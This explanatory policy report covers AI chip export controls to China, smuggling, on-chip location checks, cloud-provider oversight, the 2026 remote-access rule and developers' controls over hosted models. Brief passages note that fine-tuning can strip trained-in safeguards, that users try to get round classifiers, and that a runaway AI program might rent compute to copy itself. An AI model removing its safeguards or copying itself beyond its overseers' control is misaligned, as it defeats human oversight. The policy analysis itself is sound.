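In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the export licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. According to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the US government had approved 879,868, about a quarter. Tencent was cleared to buy 150,000, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, and Alibaba was cleared to buy 75,000. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The records listed every approved order as not yet shipped.

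Deliveries stayed small over the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing had begun to require its own import approvals. In August, James (2026) described the first deliveries under that system in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* and noted that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

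CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing two people, that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips in Hong Kong had already reached China.

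The size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says this covers the whole Hopper family, not just the H200. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that would buy 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stock as sold, or the anonymous sources may have been wrong about the number. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason.

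### Smuggling

Any total for smuggled chips is an estimate, because no customs office counts them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked from press reports and other public evidence, and had to judge how much smuggling never became public. Ten thousand chips would supply a few university laboratories and small companies, while 140,000 would fill a data centre larger than xAI's original Colossus.

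Prices are partial evidence of how well the controls work. CNA's sources said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, around three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server, which no Chinese company could legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan. So banned chips were on sale, but smugglers were not bringing in enough of them to meet demand. Beijing's import restrictions, which also kept H200s off the market, probably caused some of the rise in H200 prices.

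In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The network's workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that didn't exist. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about where the machines would end up. Nvidia had first sold its chips lawfully, and the deception came later, among companies it did not control.

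The slowest case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises reporting that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named, until 23 November 2026, when it also listed six other Southeast Asian companies. By then the press had reported that US intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, of working for China. Beijing denies this. A smuggler can register a new company in days, so a listing that takes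 a year will mostly catch companies that have already finished smuggling.

### Did the controls slow China or push it to build its own?

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has to make its most advanced chips without ASML's best machines, which raises its costs and the share of chips that fail. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026, roughly double the year before, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Huawei also got processors from TSMC, the narrowest point in the supply chain. TSMC had unwittingly made them for Huawei, by some estimates more than two million, through another Chinese customer that it cut off in 2024.

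Those who think the controls worked point to what Chinese developers have said and bought. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules still allow in the autumn of 2026, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Companies with enough good domestic chips would be unlikely to place such orders. Chinese chips also cannot yet match some capabilities of Nvidia's H200.

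DeepSeek is a difficult example for both critics and supporters of the export controls. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limit. Critics argue that the controls forced DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently. Supporters reply that the model depended on a loophole that the US government took a year to close, and that DeepSeek would have done better with more chips.

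The opposing view is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market, which no subsidy could have done. Huang argued for years that shutting out American companies would help their Chinese competitors, and said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He had an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but it isn't foolish. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones let smuggling persist. The model shows that strict controls can backfire, but doesn't measure whether they have.

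Beijing's handling of the H200 is the best evidence that China's shift to domestic chips now continues even when US chips are on offer. Washington offered the chip and Chinese companies wanted it, but their government still held most of the supply at the border. Meanwhile, according to James's article, domestic chips were taking over the market. However, China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have sought independence anyway. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and made companies like Tencent more willing to put up with worse chips for a time.

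The two readings are compatible. The controls seem to have limited Chinese developers' computing power since 2022, and they also strengthened the case for replacing American suppliers. Which effect matters more in the long run depends largely on whether SMIC can greatly increase its output with older machines. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment therefore matter more than any particular rule about Nvidia's chips, but those restrictions are far from complete. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

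### What hardware could do

An export licence has little force once the chip has left the warehouse. Engineers and policy researchers have therefore proposed building some control into the hardware, so that a chip can report where it is or stop working when it shouldn't be there. Ansari collected 20 such mechanisms, together with administrative ones like inspection, and rated how close each is to use. The ratings come from published literature and not from tests, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. These are the ones most relevant to exports:

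| Rating | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection; analysis of trade data; export controls themselves |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software; a registry of chips |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; off-switches in the hardware; location checks that resist physical tampering |
| Speculative | On-chip limits on links between chips; approval of a training run by several governments |

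Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the time t between question and answer sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore quickly enough to pass as a local one. A smuggler can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. The method is less useful close to a border, because each millisecond of ordinary network delay adds 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. It fails if someone extracts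 the chip's key and answers from another machine. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Nvidia already has a product of this kind. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which covers more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A program on the server sends data to Nvidia, which judges the chips' location partly from network delay. The software can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on Blackwell and later generations (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). Reports from the H200 are easier to forge because it is older and lacks this check.

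The software will be most useful with companies that intend to obey, since a smuggler can choose not to run it. If a chip stops reporting, Nvidia will know that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has announced no penalties. A chip can also stay where it should be while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department tried to narrow this gap with a rule on remote access in November 2026.

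Off-switches would go much further. In a design by James Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the blocks make the chip malfunction. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. But the chip's owner has physical access to it and can attack it with voltage spikes or probes, and Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for adequate defences.

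Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. If the US government could turn off Nvidia's chips, buyers would also have a good reason to choose Huawei's.

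Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, expect on-chip controls to take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Work that began in 2026 would therefore lead to widespread controls between about 2031 and 2034. The plan depends on a few friendly companies still making nearly all advanced chips by then, and China is spending heavily to change that.

### The Chip Security Act

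The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check on advanced chips sold abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its decision to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory two weeks later fits it.

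The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two other measures accompany it. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment further.

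Much would depend on how the Commerce Department carried out the Chip Security Act. The draft Foster discussed would accept inspections, signals from the chip or a company's own attestation. Signals would give the government evidence it doesn't have now. An attestation would add little, since the H200 rule already relies on what buyers say about themselves.

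## What can cloud providers see and stop?

Companies barred from buying advanced chips have often rented them in other countries. After the United States tightened its export controls, Southeast Asian countries rose quickly up the list of importers of American AI chips. An article in the National Law Review (2026) attributes much of this demand to Chinese companies renting compute, though smuggling probably accounts for some of it.

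In one respect, renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. How useful this is depends on what the provider can find out about the customer's work.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that a compute provider could play in supporting AI regulation. As a securer, it protects model weights and data from theft and keeps attackers from shutting down services that other businesses depend on. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' claims about things such as their identity or the size of a training run. As an enforcer, it refuses compute to customers who break the rules.

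Airlines already do all four jobs. They maintain security plans, keep passenger lists, check passports and turn people away at the gate. But unlike an airline, which knows where each passenger is going, a cloud provider may not know what its customer is building.

The jobs of securing and verifying can also conflict. Strong encryption protects a customer's weights from thieves, but it also hides the customer's work from the provider, so the provider may be less able to verify what the customer is doing.

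Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to the most capable models, which require computing jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. This keeps the number of customers to check small and spares ordinary businesses the paperwork. But like other controls on compute, the scheme would do nothing about most everyday misuse.

### What the provider knows

Every provider has to know whom to bill and for how much. It can also log when the customer's machines ran, how hard they worked and how much data moved between them. From these records it can estimate the size of a job:

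operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that, for a total of about 10²⁴ operations. The provider knows the number of chips, the rental period and the chips' maximum speed. It has to estimate the percentage achieved, or it can assume 100 percent and get an upper limit.

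The pattern of activity helps providers distinguish training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks while they exchange data at regular intervals. A chatbot's traffic rises and falls with its users' waking hours, and each request needs only a few chips. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to classify the largest jobs from such signs without reading anyone's files. But they expect some customers to disguise their work. Newer training methods also make the two harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training run is inference.

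| Question | What the provider can usually learn | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Name, address and payment details | A reseller or shell company may be renting for someone else |
| How big is the job? | Chip-hours, and from them the approximate number of operations | The customer may use several providers |
| When does it run? | Start, end and daily pattern | Little, for the provider's own machines |
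| Is it training or inference? | A good guess for very large jobs | Disguised or mixed work |
| What is it for? | Normally only what the customer says | Almost anything |

Legal or technical barriers can keep a provider from seeing the content of a customer's work. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider controls the hardware and could often inspect the data, but it has promised its customers not to, and privacy law may forbid it. Confidential computing prevents the provider from inspecting the data by keeping it encrypted even while the chip is working on it. Heim and colleagues hope this technology will eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work, such as which safety tests they ran, without revealing the rest. For now, a provider would need access to the customer's code and data to check such a claim.

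So the provider is much better at noticing a large job than a harmful one. Its power to stop a customer is also limited. Suspending an account ends a training run or takes a chatbot offline within minutes, but a customer that has finished training can move the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy that in under 15 minutes.

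### Identity checks for renting compute

In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim proposed that year that the government set a threshold for a customer's total computing operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they already bill. For customers above the threshold, providers would have to check identities, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. A new office in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and adjust the threshold as training methods changed. The government would also persuade allies to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise move abroad.

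The paper considers banning Chinese companies from American clouds but rejects the idea. A ban would push those companies to build their own data centres or rent from someone else, whereas a customer who rents from an American provider remains visible, and the provider can cut it off later. This argument is reasonable if the government is prepared to cut customers off. But in the meantime the customer gets the compute, and it can keep any weights it has downloaded.

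Egan and Heim also wanted the checks to confirm that every customer is a genuine legal entity, partly to stop a runaway AI program from renting machines to copy itself onto. Their scheme covers model development and leaves inference for later.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to carry out part of this idea. American cloud companies would have to verify their foreign customers and report any that trained a very powerful model, defined for the time being as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the assumptions above, that would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. In September it proposed another, which would require developers and the owners of large computing clusters to report on their own activities every quarter.

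Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The identity checks on foreign customers also rested on an earlier order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term and left in place, but the proposed rule stalled before it became binding. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the checks to American customers, since one of them could also develop a dangerous model.

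Five days before the revocation, Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing rule that controlled the chips themselves, with exemptions and caps that depended on the country's tier. In many countries, a customer could have received chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data-centre operators could have applied for approval to import many more. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, which American export law had not controlled before. Commerce dropped the rule in May 2025 and took 18 months to issue a replacement.

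### The remote-access rule

The replacement rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

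Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips or servers, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, among them China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted.

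"Knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable. BIS decides applications case by case, whereas it still presumes it will refuse most direct chip sales to restricted companies.

The rule also applies to whoever has the chips after the sale. If an operator in Japan lawfully imports chips for Japanese customers and later rents many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

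### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

An H100's score follows from its specifications. Nvidia advertises up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. Export rules do not count the skipped work, so the relevant figure is half as large, 1,979 trillion, and the score is the same as the H200's:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

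12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it provides 758 H100s, which takes 95 servers with eight chips each. The National Law Review article makes the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
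| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year, although that rule counted chips shipped, while the new limit counts the compute that restricted companies can use.

Even so, a customer with 757 H100s could stay below the threshold and, in about five months, do as much computing as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. That training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. The same customer would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order.

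The threshold limits how much compute a customer can use at once, not in total. Egan and Heim's threshold in total operations would catch a customer who used less compute at a time over a longer period, but perhaps only after the provider had added up months of bills. A capacity limit is easier to apply because the provider can check it when the customer signs the contract.

### What sellers and data centres have to do

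The rule adds up compute across linked data centres, so an operator cannot get under the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between its own sites. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites connected by a network so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A digital connection is enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is less clear whether an operator must also add up the compute of separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would use about 6.3 million TPP individually and 12.7 million together, so whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether their compute is combined.

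Anyone who sells chips to a foreign data centre must find out how it checks its customers, including whether a restricted company owns or controls any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Even when a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

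An exception covers compute that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, meaning software that ranks or suggests products and content. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception's limits are hard for data centre operators to enforce because they normally cannot see what customers do with the chips. Katten notes that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exception by requiring operators that serve recommender systems to obtain a licence after 90 days.

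The same 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to restricted companies. They must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and an application alone is not enough. The rule does not define "significant", though BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

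A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on each transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

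The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers, the yearly allowance and the control on model weights. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so chips TSMC makes in Taiwan remain under American law (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended export controls to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. Critics can fairly ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power to control these services.

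BIS has a stronger legal basis for regulating the companies that sell chips than the data centres that rent them out. American export law has long allowed it to block a shipment because of what the buyer intends to do. The law applies less clearly to an operator whose chips are already installed, although the regulations define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in how someone uses an item.

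An October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In its most disputed claim, BIS now says that this always covered data centres where a Chinese company had bought the chips or used more than half of the compute, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. Nvidia had told data-centre operators earlier in November that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This is close to the test that BIS then announced.

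The old and new tests cover different data centres. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre, it uses more than half of the compute but stays below 12 million TPP, so only the old test applies. If it rents 2,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data centre, it uses a fifth of the compute but well over 12 million TPP, so only the new test applies.

The courts may take a long time to settle any of this. Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency, so a company might have to break the rule and then dispute the penalty. Few data-centre operators are likely to try. An operator in Malaysia may have a good legal argument, but BIS can stop Nvidia from selling it the chips it needs next year.

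### Hidden customers and divided work

Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller. The reseller rents them to a start-up in Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The rule covers this in principle, because it applies to data centres whose customers train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. But to check, the chip seller has to ask the data centre, which has to ask the reseller, which has to ask the start-up.

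A data centre that refuses to answer questions counts against itself, but one that lies plausibly may escape suspicion. BIS itself approved New Matrix, the buyer with the empty building, and a reseller in Bangkok is unlikely to investigate its customers more thoroughly than the US government does. Katten advises operators to write contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the operator inspect records and end the service. Such terms make it easier to remove a dishonest customer but do little to identify one.

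Honest companies may find the same provision hard to apply. A British developer might rent a data centre in Japan, run its chatbot there and sell the service to thousands of businesses, including a Chinese airline. It isn't obvious how the data centre's operator would learn about the airline or calculate its share of the compute.

A restricted company can also divide its work among unrelated providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three companies in different countries, each provides about 11 million TPP and needs no licence, but the customer has more than 33 million. None of the three could easily discover the other rentals. BIS could not add them up either, because the monthly reports cover shipments of hardware rather than the customers who later rent it. Egan and Heim foresaw the problem and recommended that providers share information with each other and with the government. They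 also asked for guidance on antitrust law, since competitors who share customer information might otherwise break it. Dividing the work, like splitting a job to stay below a reporting threshold, would slow down one big training run but barely hinder a company that ran a finished model or trained several smaller ones.

### Data centres that the rule misses

The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because export law covers goods that leave the country. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, though sanctions and other laws might still stop it. The government can at least serve an American data centre with a subpoena, but it has to know which customer to ask about. The Commerce Department had planned checks on American clouds, but less than three years later it had imposed checks only on foreign ones.

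A company that owns its chips has no outside provider to check on it. Google, Meta and xAI, for example, run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would give such companies the same duties as other providers, so that none could avoid the rules by calling its work internal. But when the provider and the customer are the same company, verification by the provider is self-reporting unless an outside inspector checks it.

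The provisions on remote access also do not cover Chinese companies that own chips in China, though some export controls still apply to them. The H200 policy of January 2026 requires the buyer to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones (Federal Register, 2026). The United States is therefore relying on a Chinese cloud company to turn away customers such as the Chinese military, which the company would find hard to do.

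### Microsoft and Unit 8200

American export rules mostly depend on who the customer is and how much compute it uses. In the best-known case of a cloud provider cutting off a government customer for misuse, Microsoft already knew both of these things about the customer, Israel's defence ministry, but didn't know what the ministry kept on Microsoft's servers.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

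Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate the new allegations. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft said it had disabled specific storage and AI services for the ministry, while leaving other contracts in place. Brad Smith, the company's president, thanked The Guardian and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

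Microsoft therefore had much of the evidence in its own offices, but examined it properly only because of a leak. A large storage bill for a defence ministry is not suspicious in itself. Regular inspection of customers' files might have revealed the recordings earlier, but hospitals, banks and foreign governments also use Azure and would have good reason to object.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported, citing people familiar with the transfer, that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. If the report is right, the move was much faster than Microsoft's response, which took seven weeks to investigate and cut the unit off. Microsoft could have frozen the data while it investigated,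 but it would have been acting on a newspaper article, and other customers would have wondered whether the same could happen to them.

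## What can a developer control once its model is in use?

The developer of a hosted model can read its users' conversations, whereas Microsoft had promised not to look at its customers' files and so learned from a newspaper what Unit 8200 kept on its servers. The developer can also change the model for all users at once or stop running it. It gives up nearly all of this power if it publishes the model's weights.

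### From the contract to the off switch

A developer's mildest form of control is its terms of use, which typically forbid fraud, malware and weapons work. A company that builds a product on the model usually has to hold its own users to similar rules. The terms let the developer close an account without proving a crime, but they don't stop anyone by themselves.

A developer may have only an email address, a phone number and a payment card for a member of the public who opens an account. It knows more about a business customer but less about that customer's users. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the developer sees the bank's account and the text of the questions, but not who is typing. A developer can choose in advance who uses its riskiest models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for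 organisations that defend important software.

Developers also limit service by region. According to the Substack writer Okhodjaev, OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, which omits Russia and Belarus, and warns that it may suspend accounts that connect from anywhere else. In mid-2024 OpenAI tightened its enforcement against traffic from unsupported countries, including China. Such checks depend heavily on the user's internet address, which a virtual private network can disguise by relaying the traffic through another country. A developer's list may also not bind its partners, as ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft shows.

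A developer's greatest advantage over a cloud provider is in monitoring. The developer's staff cannot read millions of conversations, so it uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for the general public. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as those to build a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, although some customers dislike this.

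A wide margin is expensive because harmful requests are rare. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake, then

share of blocked requests that are harmful = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless.

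The developer can respond to what it finds by retraining the model, putting a new classifier in front of it, or sending some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic, for example, passes blocked Fable 5 requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Users cannot decline these changes the way they could decline a software update on their own computer. The developer can also make the model give worse answers instead of refusing. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 initially gave degraded answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models, which was controversial.

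As a last resort, a developer can take a hosted model offline in minutes, but it cannot recall the code and text that the model has already produced. It also cannot undo distillation, in which someone trains another model on a huge number of the first model's answers.

### How much of this can an outsider check?

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) applied the method of his hardware study to 20 mechanisms for governing a model after training, which he grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Drawing on academic papers and on documents from four large companies, he found that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially for 15 of the 20. A second rater independently scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed with him on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

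A high rating means the technology exists, but not that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari found that the mechanisms work against users of low to medium skill when the deployer cooperates, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A dishonest deployer might lie about which model is answering or tamper with the evidence. Customers who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) can remove safeguards that developers trained into it. Filters outside the model can still work after fine-tuning if the platform's operator keeps them on.

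A researcher outside the company can check some of the developer's powers by opening an account, much as the spam researchers made test purchases.

| Power | Current use | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Universal | The wording, but not how often the developer enforces it |
| Account checks | Common, often light | What a new user has to provide |
| Regional limits | Common | The list of countries, and whether a connection from elsewhere fails |
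| Monitoring | Common | Very little, because the logs are private |
| Changes to the model | Frequent | Whether the model refuses a particular request, but not everything that changed |
| Withdrawal | Usually to retire old models | Whether the model still answers |

Outsiders can notice a refusal more easily than a deliberately poor answer, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Error rates are even harder for them to check. Anthropic says that a classifier it added to Fable 5 in late June blocks one technique in over 99 percent of cases, but a researcher would need the test cases as well as an account to confirm that figure.

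### Why the law starts with developers

A regulator can identify the few companies that train leading models, whereas thousands of businesses use those models. A developer also knows how it trained and tested its model, and its corrections can reach every product built on that model. Recent laws therefore put their main duties on developers, and most use the amount of training compute to decide which developers to cover.

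| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that supply such models in the EU; the law presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
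| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, reports on new models, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Large developers, on thresholds close to California's | A published safety framework, reports of incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

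Illinois has taken the same route with SB 315, which also puts duties on developers.

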